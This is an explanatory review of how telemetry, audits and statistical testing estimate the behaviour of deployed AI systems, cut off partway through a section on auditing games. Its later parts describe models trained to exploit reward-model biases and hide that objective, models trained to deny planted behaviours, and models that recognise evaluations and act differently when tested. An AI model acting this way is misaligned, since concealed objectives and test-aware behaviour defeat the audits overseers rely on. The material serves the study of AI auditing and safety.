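# What External Audits and Behavioural Telemetry Reveal About Deployed AI Systems, and What They Miss

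## Deployed AI systems and the ways their condition is measured

A deployed AI system consists of an AI model, the operator's instructions, the tools the model can call, the safeguards, the software that serves it, the people who use it and the organisation that runs it. Examples include chatbots, coding assistants and automated agents that handle customer complaints. Operators, regulators and the public want to know how such a system currently behaves, for instance whether it gives safe advice or treats groups of people alike. They cannot look this up, so they infer it from telemetry, the records the system produces automatically as it runs, and from audits, structured examinations by the operator or by outsiders.

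### The model and the system around it

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed how laws, standards and research papers use the terms "model" and "system". They defined a model narrowly, as its trained parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. They defined a system as one or more models plus an interface to the outside world, any additional components and the configuration that connects them. They note that Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act similarly treats a model as becoming a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added.

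To make the boundary usable, Sun and colleagues sorted the parts of a typical chatbot. They placed the system prompt (standing instructions the operator supplies with each conversation) outside the model, along with the database the chatbot searches for documents and the temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Filters on inputs and outputs belong to the system, though a filter may contain a small trained model. A fine-tuning adapter, a set of extra trained weights attached to the original ones, counts as part of the model.

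Everything in a deployed AI system other than the model can change while the model's weights stay the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, uses the term configuration drift for how such changes make an audit's findings out of date. An operator can enable a new tool, relax a filter's threshold, swap one safety classifier for another, or route some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day. For example, a chatbot on a pharmacy's website might have instructions to refer every question about dosage to a pharmacist. Someone might then remove that line while shortening the instructions to speed up replies. The weights would be unchanged, and the chatbot would look the same to customers.

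The distinction between a model and the system built on it has already mattered in court. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chat app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court faulted the system's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that system-level components had elicited the model's behaviour. Company documentation has also shifted from models to systems. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" from GPT-4 onward, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7.

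Sun and colleagues' definition does not include users or the operating organisation, but any account of how a system behaves in practice should. The share of a chatbot's answers that are harmful depends partly on what people ask it, and how long a fault lasts depends on whether anyone at the company reads the complaints.

### State, behaviour and the step between them

The state of a deployed system is everything about it at a given moment that determines how it will behave. Nobody observes it in full. The operator can inspect the system prompt and the weights, but the weights are billions of numbers that don't show how the model will answer next week's questions. In control engineering, observability means whether a system's measurements are enough to work out its hidden state.

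How often an assistant now gives unsafe medical advice is a fact about its state, whereas a finding that reviewers read 1,000 of last month's answers and judged 12 unsafe is a record of its behaviour. The record covers only a sample of past answers and depends on the reviewers' judgement. Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question safely once and unsafely the next time. The current rate of unsafe answers is therefore a probability, which cannot be determined from a single conversation. It also depends on what users ask. A winter flu outbreak that leads more parents to ask about children's doses could raise the rate even if no component of the system changed.

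An estimator is a procedure for judging an unseen quantity from observations. A cook uses one when tasting a spoonful to judge the salt in a whole pot, and it works if someone has stirred the pot. Dividing 12 by 1,000 is also an estimator. The result, 1.2 per cent, is a fair estimate of the current rate if the 1,000 answers resemble the ones the reviewers never read, the reviewers judged correctly, and nothing important has changed since last month.

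Whether the sample resembles the rest of a system's activity depends first on coverage, the share of that activity that a measurement can reach. If some of a chatbot's business customers forbid the operator to keep their conversations, a review of stored conversations will miss them, and reading more of the others won't change that.

Checking the reviewers requires ground truth, the correct answer to compare a measurement against. Unlike for a weather forecast, ground truth for a chatbot's medical advice often never becomes available, because a person who took the wrong dose may not connect it with the chatbot or may not report it. Operators instead rely on labels from human reviewers or classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), and both make mistakes.

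A small calculation gives a sense of how much those mistakes can matter. Suppose that 1 per cent of a system's answers are unsafe, and that a classifier catches 80 per cent of the unsafe answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are unsafe and the classifier flags 80 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 safe ones. The operator's dashboard then displays 179 flags, or 1.79 per cent, which is nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the flags are false. In general, if *p* is the true rate, *s* the share of unsafe answers that the classifier catches and *f* the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake, the flagged rate *q* is

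*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so that *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

An operator who knows *s* and *f* can recover the true 1 per cent from the misleading 1.79 per cent. But learning *s* and *f* requires running the classifier on answers that already have correct labels, so the operator still needs ground truth.

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or effects relative to a baseline. For example, when spammers change their wording, an unchanged email filter lets more junk through. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, warn that a model's performance can decline in this way without any obvious failure, while processor and memory readings stay normal.

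Those readings matter to engineers, but few people outside the company would hold it to account for them. A responsibility-relevant property is a feature of the system that others expect its operator to answer for, such as fairness between groups, users' reliance on the system or the harm it causes. These properties are usually much harder to measure than the ones engineers track.

### Telemetry and what one logged interaction contains

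Telemetry for AI systems grew out of ordinary software monitoring and uses the same terms. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common standards for telemetry, describes three main forms. A log is a timestamped message from one component. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. A trace records the path of a single request through all the services that handle it, and is made up of spans, each covering one unit of work.

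At the imaginary pharmacy, a log might record that the safety filter blocked an answer at 14:02. A metric would give the share of answers the filter blocked that day. A trace would follow one customer's question through the filter, the model and a search of the drug leaflets, and back to the screen. A jump in blocked answers would appear first in the metric, but an engineer would need the traces to find out which step had changed. None of these records prevents anything, and *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that sells monitoring software, makes this distinction by calling observability descriptive and governance prescriptive.

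For language models there is now a draft standard for what the record of one interaction should hold. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which still has the status "Development", illustrates it with a question about the weather in Paris. The model responds by requesting a weather tool, with Paris as the location. The tool returns rain and 57°F, and the model puts that into a sentence for the user. The record of such a call can include:

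- the type of operation and the provider of the model
- the model that the application requested and the model that actually answered
- an identifier that ties together the messages of one conversation
- settings such as the temperature and the maximum length of the answer
- the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that went in and came out
- the reason the model stopped, and the type of error if the call failed

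The entry recording which model answered is one of the few places where someone might detect that one model has replaced another under the same product name. The conventions recommend this entry but do not require it.

The standard record leaves out the conversation. By default, OpenTelemetry advises against capturing the instructions, the user's messages or the model's replies, because they are sensitive and often large, which creates problems of storage cost, regulation and access. Operators can choose to attach the text to the record. For systems in live use with heavy traffic or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry suggests keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the record. The arguments and results of tool calls are also optional. A default record of one exchange might therefore amount to 100 tokens in, 180 tokens out and a normal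 stop, whether the model gave a correct answer about Paris or a dangerous one about paracetamol.

Tool calls can also go unrecorded. Application code often runs tools directly, and the conventions encourage developers to record by hand any calls that automatic recording misses. If a developer forgets, the trace omits those calls, and the rest of it may not reveal the omission.

An operator that keeps more detail about each conversation can better judge what its system is doing, but it also holds more information about people who may have been asking about their health. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes workshops in which practitioners said it was difficult to make a system transparent without invading its users' privacy.

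### Internal and external audits

An audit starts from a question, whereas telemetry accumulates whether or not anyone has one. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards.

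In an internal audit, the organisation that builds or runs the system examines it. At the pharmacy, staff might ask the live chatbot a fixed set of dosage questions, read a sample of real conversations and check who approved Tuesday's change to the instructions. Insiders can in principle look at anything, but *Frontier AI Auditing* identifies two other weaknesses. Developers have a limited ability to foresee how their systems will cause harm in the outside world, and they have commercial reasons to reach a convenient answer, including pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

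People outside the organisation carry out external audits, with or without its cooperation. What they can establish depends heavily on their access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, and anyone with an ordinary account has some form of this access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and lets auditors choose which situations to test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum may not be enough for a rigorous audit. However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far in describing the results of black-box audits as guaranteed to be faithful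 to how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the auditor's queries reach the configuration the public uses and the model treats an auditor like any other user.

Grey-box access also gives auditors some internal information, such as the model's written reasoning, the raw scores used to calculate the probability of each next word, or samples of internal logs. White-box access lets auditors examine the model's weights and internal activity as well as its outputs. Some companies may also let auditors retrain the model, or lend them a version with most of the safeguards removed so that refusals do not hide its capabilities.

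Even full access to a model's weights leaves out most of the deployed system. The weights contain no information about how many people asked about drug doses last week or who decided to relax a filter. An auditor needs documents, staff and usage data to find that out. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists many such sources, including system prompts, routing rules, system logs, board minutes, approval emails, employee interviews and user complaints. An auditor with some of these but no access to the weights may well be better able to judge the system's present state than one with only the weights.

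The same proposal defines four assurance levels, with stronger conclusions requiring more access. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks testing one system, mostly through queries, and accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. The auditor could then report, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At the next level, the auditor works for months, uses internal documents and interviews, and checks that the model being tested is the one the public uses. The highest level is meant to detect deliberate deception by the company, but the proposal described this level as not yet feasible in January 2026.

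### Why tests before release do not settle the present state

Developers now commonly test their systems before release, and a good test can rule out a bad product. But the result describes one configuration, under one set of conditions, on one date. Rao and colleagues note that most such tests take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that the same input may produce quite different outputs from one run to the next. After release, the operator changes the configuration, users change their habits, and the system may be used in a workplace its developers never considered.

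A more awkward problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or internal, that someone is probably testing it. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected an evaluation, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. If they do, even a thorough, recent test of the right configuration could mislead auditors about how the system behaves with the public.

Repeating every test every day would be expensive, and parts of the system hardly change from month to month. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes to time each check according to how quickly the thing it examines changes. Governance and safety culture would get a deep review once or twice a year. A release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Configuration, drift and patterns of use would need continuous automated monitoring. The proposal also calls for an explicit validity period, after which nobody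 should treat a finding as current.

To judge any measurement of a running system, one has to ask which part of the system's activity it covers, how accurate it is given the errors in its labels and the scarcity of ground truth, how soon it would detect a change, and who holds the result. A change like the pharmacy's on Tuesday might take minutes to detect with a well-chosen metric and a year with an annual audit. The pharmacy could learn of the missing line from its own records that afternoon, while its customers and its regulator might have only the answers on the screen to go on.

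## What theory says can be recovered from observed behaviour

Control engineers have long inferred hidden conditions from instrument readings. Power station operators, for example, can't look inside a running turbine, so they judge its condition from temperatures, pressures and vibration. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) applies control engineers' notation to deployed AI systems, including the people who use and run them.

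### A control model of a deployed system

The model has two equations:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*), *w*(*t*))

*y*(*t*) = *h*(*x*(*t*)) + *v*(*t*)

The index *t* counts audit periods or decision points. The state *x*(*t*) includes the model version, the interface settings and human habits, such as how readily staff override a recommendation. The operator's interventions, such as tightening a threshold or restoring an earlier version, are *u*(*t*). Disturbances the operator does not choose, such as an attack or a change in who uses the system, are *w*(*t*). The function *f* determines the next state from all of these.

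Observers see only the measurements, *y*(*t*). The function *h* describes how the state produces them, and *v*(*t*) is the error, which Basir takes to include noise, sampling bias and reporting delay. In the pharmacy example, deleting the line about dosage questions was an intervention, a flu outbreak would be a disturbance, and the daily share of blocked answers is a measurement.

In control engineering, an observer is a procedure that keeps a running estimate of the state. It predicts the next state using *f*, calculates the expected instrument reading using *h*, and corrects the estimate when the actual reading differs. Basir gives this role to telemetry and audits. Telemetry would supply frequent readings, and audits would supply occasional, more detailed ones.

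But an observer of this kind needs a known *f* and *h*. For a turbine, they come from physics. For the pharmacy's chatbot, *f* would have to predict how customers react to a reworded refusal, and *h* how many complaints follow from a given rate of bad advice. Nobody has written these functions for a real deployment, and Basir leaves both unspecified, so the equations are a good way to organise the problem but can't yet produce an estimate.

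The error term also covers too many different problems. Averaging many readings reduces random noise but not sampling bias, such as the bias from leaving out conversations the operator may not keep. A complaint that arrives three weeks late describes the system as it was three weeks earlier, so a delay isn't really an added error.

Then there are the measurements themselves. Basir proposes four main signals and assumes that operators can calculate them:

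- Fairness drift is a statistical distance between the system's current predictions for a demographic group and its predictions at a baseline date, so it requires group labels.
- Autonomy preservation is one minus the share of decisions made without meaningful human review.
- Cognitive burden is a weighted sum of the time users spend switching tasks, the time they spend on explanations and their score on a workload questionnaire.
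- Explanation clarity is the average comprehension score of a group of users.

A log can record that a nurse clicked "accept", but not whether she thought about it first. To find that out, someone would have to keep giving users questionnaires and comprehension tests. The paper has two formulas for autonomy preservation, one based on unreviewed decisions and the other on forced or irreversible user actions, so two hospitals could report different quantities under the same name.

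Basir calls the formulation "illustrative rather than prescriptive" and says it does not formally guarantee that a system will stay within its limits under all disturbances. The case studies, on hospital triage, cooperating vehicles and benefit claims, describe how the scheme would apply but contain no deployment data. The model does offer a precise way to ask whether two different states could produce the same readings.

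### Observability and the rank condition

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán worked out when a linear system is observable, meaning that its readings over time determine its state. In a linear system, each reading and each component of the next state is a weighted sum of the present state's components. Without interventions or noise, *x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) and *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*), where *x* is the state, *y* is the readings, and *A* and *C* are matrices of known weights. If the state has *n* components, the system is observable exactly when the matrix made by stacking the rows of *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ has rank *n*, which means it supplies *n* independent equations for the *n* unknowns.

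Suppose a system serves two groups of equal size, with error rates *a* and *b*, and the operator logs only the average, *y* = (*a* + *b*)/2. The log shows 10 per cent if both rates are 10 per cent, but also if one is 5 per cent and the other 15. If the rates stay constant, each new reading repeats the first equation. The equations therefore have rank 1 with two unknowns, and even ten years of perfect readings would not distinguish the two cases.

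The average still contains some information. If it is 10 per cent, the two groups' error rates, *a* and *b*, add up to 20 per cent, so neither can be above 20 per cent. The average is enough for an operator who only has to answer for the overall rate, but the gap between the groups could be anything from zero to 20 points. Observability therefore depends on the property in question as well as on the system. If the operator logs a group label with each error, *a* and *b* can be measured separately and the ambiguity disappears.

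Knowledge of how the system changes can sometimes replace the missing label. Suppose that *a* is constant and that *b* is known to shrink by a tenth each period, perhaps because the operator is steadily correcting a fault that affects only the second group. The first two readings are then

*y*₀ = (*a* + *b*)/2 and *y*₁ = (*a* + 0.9*b*)/2.

Subtracting gives *y*₀ − *y*₁ = 0.05*b*, so *b* = 20(*y*₀ − *y*₁), and *a* = 2*y*₀ − *b*. The rank is now 2, and two exact readings of the average recover both groups' starting rates. Real readings are not exact, though, and the formula multiplies their errors by 20. If each can be wrong by 0.1 percentage points, the estimate of *b* can be wrong by 4 points:

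| Readings of the average (%) | Inferred *a* (%) | Inferred *b* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.00, then 9.25 (exact) | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 10.10, then 9.15 | 1.2 | 19.0 |
| 9.90, then 9.35 | 8.8 | 11.0 |

The true gap between the groups is 10 points, but from these readings it could be anywhere from about 2 to 18. With an error rate near 10 per cent, even a 95 per cent margin of error of 0.1 points requires about 350,000 correctly labelled answers in each period.

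Waiting longer between readings helps, because the second group's rate has more time to move. Comparing the first reading with one taken ten periods later cuts the possible error in *b* from 4 points to about 0.6, but it also relies on the assumed rate of improvement for all ten periods. If *b* actually shrinks by a twentieth each period, the second exact reading is 9.625 per cent and the formula gives *b* = 7.5 and *a* = 12.5. The operator would conclude that the wrong group was worse off. A system that is mathematically observable can therefore be impossible to observe in practice, and an error in *f* can distort the estimates more than noise in the readings does.

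### What summaries of logs can lose

Logs often reach managers and regulators as averages, charts or scores. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits what anyone can learn from them. If the state *X* gives rise to a record *Y*, and someone calculates a summary *Z* from *Y* alone, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Here *I* is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, usually measured in bits. No calculation on a record can produce more information about the state than the record already contains.

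A regulator might consider two cases equally likely: both groups have an error rate of 10 per cent, or the first group's rate is 5 per cent and the second's is 15. This is one bit of uncertainty, and a long enough log with group labels would remove nearly all of it. If the log has no labels and each answer is equally likely to have come from either group, every answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong in both cases. The log then contains no information about which case is true, and nor does any trend line, fairness score or written report derived from it.

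A summary can sometimes keep all the information in the data that is relevant to a question. If 1,000 tests are independent and have the same chance of failing, the number of failures is as informative about that chance as the full list of results. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient. But the count is sufficient only for estimating that chance, and it can't show whether all the failures came on Tuesday afternoon. An operator who keeps only summaries therefore decides in advance which questions anyone can answer later.

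The default OpenTelemetry record omits the text of the conversation, so an operator can detect a dangerous answer from it only if such answers happen to differ from others in length or some other recorded feature. The operator can still question the chatbot again or look for complaints. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because both provide new observations.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the inequality to safety tests in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Relabelling or combining the results cannot add evidence, so an auditor who receives only a list of passes and failures cannot learn more by computing a new index from it. A stricter judge who goes back to the full answers, however, might find failures that the original judge missed. Kaur adds that if a model detects that it is being tested and follows one strategy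 throughout, all the tests together can provide no more information than that strategy does.

### Rare failures and clean test results

Even a complete record may contain no example of the failure that matters. Suppose a system fails once in a million uses and testers send it 10,000 independent queries, drawn in the same way as real ones. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent.

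If a system answers *n* test queries without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This bound comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the failure rate at which a test with no failures would be only 5 per cent likely. Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 10,000 queries, the bound is about 0.03 per cent, which would mean 300,000 failures a day in a system used a billion times daily.

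| True failure rate | Chance that 10,000 queries show a failure | Clean queries needed to rule the rate out at 95% confidence | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | nearly 100% | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | about 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | about 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | about 3 million | 1,000 |

These figures assume that the queries are independent and that whoever scores the answers catches every failure. Ten thousand rewordings of twenty questions may provide little more information than twenty queries. A billion uses a day is a realistic scale, and it has motivated several recent papers, including *Estimating Tail Risks*, which is described below.

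Clean results are still good evidence about common failures. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model fails 1 per cent of the time or 0.5 per cent. A run of 138 prompts without a failure halves the odds in favour of the higher rate, and a run of 458 cuts them to a tenth of their starting value. If both rates are ten times lower, 520 clean prompts reduce the odds by only 23 per cent. Kaur also argues that above a certain failure rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is easy to misread. At a 1 per cent rate, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate.

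Developers with access to real conversations can run much larger tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, but their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was still about 0.003 per cent, or 30,000 cases in a billion uses. They also predicted that one kind of cheating by GPT-5.4 would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute this error, the largest for that model, mainly to differences between the replay and the live environment.

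For AI agents, which can try a task repeatedly, the meaning of a clean result also depends on how much progress a failed attempt loses. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests that divide a dangerous task into steps and start the agent from a prepared position at each one. Suppose there are four steps and the agent fails all ten tries at each. If any failure in real use would send it back to the beginning, this record supports the claim, at 97.5 per cent confidence, that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent would keep the steps it had completed, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

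The difference arises because an agent that loses its progress needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps it needs four at any point. With a one-in-ten chance at each step, ten attempts give the first agent at most a 0.07 per cent chance of finishing and the second about 1.3 per cent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume, though the test does not check it, that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than from the prepared position, whatever has happened before.

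Sampling methods can estimate some small probabilities with far fewer queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers make an unsafe version of a model, collect its answers to a question, and weight each answer by how likely the original model is to give it. This estimates how often the original would answer that question harmfully, but not how often users will ask it.

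*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces a rare kind of output by breaking the rare event into a series of more common ones. The method sends the model a batch of prompts, keeps those that produced the most extreme responses, generates variations on them and repeats. If three rounds each keep the most extreme tenth, the final group represents 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one prompt in 1,000. The paper studies repetitive output and extremely long output, and it needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model would produce the latter.

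A probability must be defined over a population of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues generate theirs by turning random numbers into strings of tokens. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) emphasises more generally that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability.

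### Two systems that pass the same tests

A more general limit concerns systems that differ only on rare inputs. Suppose two pharmacy chatbots behave identically, except that when a customer writes in Portuguese, one gives correct doses and the other gives wrong ones. Each randomly chosen test question has a probability *e* of being in Portuguese, here 1 in 100,000. If both chatbots receive the same questions and none is in Portuguese, their answers have the same distribution, and no analysis can tell which chatbot produced which set.

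If each question has probability *e* of being in Portuguese, the chance that *n* independent questions include at least one such question is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is never more than *ne*. With 10,000 questions, the chance is 9.5 per cent. Whatever rule the testers use, they can therefore be at most 9.5 percentage points more likely to fail the dangerous chatbot than the safe one.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this argument into a lower bound on error for evaluators who see only inputs and outputs. Let *d* be the share of real use in which the two systems differ, and *L* the difference in average harm there, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any method of estimating harm in deployment, the expected error for at least one of the systems is no less than

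(*dL*/4)(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of the pharmacy's customers write in Portuguese and *L* is 1, the bound is about 1.1 percentage points after 10,000 tests. The bound is conservative. An evaluator who learned nothing would do best to guess the midpoint between 0 and 5 per cent, and would be 2.5 points out either way.

The bound matters most when *e* is small and *d* is large, which can happen without anyone intending it. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow and then goes to an owner in a snowy region. The extreme case would be a model that could recognise tests and misbehave only outside them.

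Srivastava shows that in the worst case, using each answer to decide what to ask next works no better than choosing questions at random. If the dangerous inputs are scattered randomly among all possible inputs, every query has the same chance *e* of finding one, however carefully the auditor chooses it, and the probability that *n* queries find any is at most *ne*.

This second result is less alarming than it may sound, because real users in that construction also meet the dangerous inputs, at an average rate of *e*. The lower bound on the auditor's error shrinks to (*eL*/4)(1 − *ne*). Srivastava has to add a cryptographic secret to make a failure common in use yet almost impossible for any auditor to find. Someone in the deployment environment uses the secret to create inputs that trigger the failure, and an auditor without it could not feasibly find those inputs.

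Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case constructions and don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. Ordinary faults often have a pattern that an auditor can guess, and a good guess can help more than a very large sample because *e* depends on the test as well as the system. An auditor who suspected a language problem might put one question in twenty in Portuguese, which would raise *e* from 0.00001 to 0.05. Sixty questions would then have about a 95 per cent chance of including one that exposed the fault.

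Kaur quantifies this advantage. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed attack is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in a passive test designed to distinguish failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. An attack that succeeds against 90 per cent of both provides no evidence either way, so a high success rate alone does not make an attack a good test.

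### Forecasting failures that have not yet occurred

The bounds on clean tests treat each result as a pass or a failure. A model's probabilities contain more information, because two prompts can both receive safe answers even though one was much more likely to produce a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

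One forecasting method uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The method converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out very small values. It then plots the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives reason to expect a roughly straight line. Extending the line forecasts the highest elicitation probability among a larger number of queries.

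For example, suppose the worst 1 per cent of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst 0.1 per cent at least 10⁻⁴. Making the query ten times rarer reduces the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. A straight line on this scale means the same factor applies at each further step. The worst query in 10,000 should then have an exponent of about 2.7, or a one-in-460 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 100,000 an exponent of about 1.8, or a one-in-60 chance.

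Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that an AI model had written to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The method also gave accurate results for system prompts that might lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

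This improves on counting failures, but it assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the deployment queries and that the line stays straight beyond the data. The largest deployments in the experiments were 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. The attackers in the misuse experiments also did not adapt to the model's responses, though real attackers may.

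Limited access also makes measurement harder. In most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a particular harmful text, which they calculated directly from the model's word probabilities. Someone who sees only the model's answers has to sample many responses to each query. When the researchers tried this, they needed at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries.

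*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tests the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real users' chatbot conversations. It measures the probability that a model will begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one example, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment had only about eight times as many prompts as the test (2,050 versus 250).

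One explanation is that deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a game in which users try to make a model reveal a password. Optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87 per cent chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only ordinary prompts. If a model's scores on those are a poor guide to its scores on the optimised attacks, a forecaster who sees only ordinary prompts can't do much better. This is the same problem as with the two pharmacy chatbots, and near misses don't solve it unless some of them involve the rare kind of input.

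Schwarzer and Niekum therefore tried changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly divided a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The training needed examples of the rare attacks, so it offers little protection against a kind of input nobody has thought of. A model might also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply, in text the score did not cover. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each 4-billion-parameter model in a harder version of the game. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained model in none.

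## Experiments in which auditors search for a planted fault

When auditors find nothing wrong with a real system, usually no one can check whether they missed something. In an auditing game, researchers can check because they planted the fault themselves. They train a model to have a particular hidden trait, give the model to auditors who don't know what the trait is, and compare the auditors' conclusions with the truth.

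An auditing game can in principle measure what share of real faults an audit catches and what share of sound systems it wrongly flags, the same two rates an operator needs for a classifier. Most games so far have measured only the first. They have also tested models with little more than a short system prompt, rather than deployed systems with filters, customers and staff.

### A hidden objective and four human teams

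In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described an influential game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The planted trait involved reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models make systematic errors, such as giving higher scores to answers with some irrelevant feature. The researchers trained a chatbot to exploit these errors, aiming for high scores instead of good answers, and to conceal that it was doing so.

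Anthropic later rebuilt the model from openly available parts and described the three-stage training recipe in *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*. In the first stage, which imitated ordinary pretraining, the model learned from synthetic documents describing 52 reward-model biases. The original researchers also used adversarial training, in which they tried to extract the secret and then trained the model to resist those attempts. Anthropic reports that the rebuilt model's behaviour in new situations was consistent with it having adopted the objective.

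Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four human teams discovered the original model's objective. This was good evidence that an audit could uncover a concealed objective, but four attempts are too few to estimate how often it would, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. The same teams could not repeat the audit because they now knew the objective.

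AI agents can play the game repeatedly without memory of earlier attempts. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent found the objective in 13 per cent of runs. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools, which make a model's internal activity readable. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and the success rate rose to 42 per cent when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Both figures may overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic had used the same game to develop them.

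### AuditBench and the gap between a tool and an audit

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test with 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in four versions of the same model, making 56 models in all. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents describing it. They then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using one of two methods. The milder method only showed the model evasive answers to imitate, while the stronger one also penalised admissions.

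The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing and write system prompts for it, and in most runs it had one additional tool. After a limited investigation, it listed ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs per model in each of 13 set-ups, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

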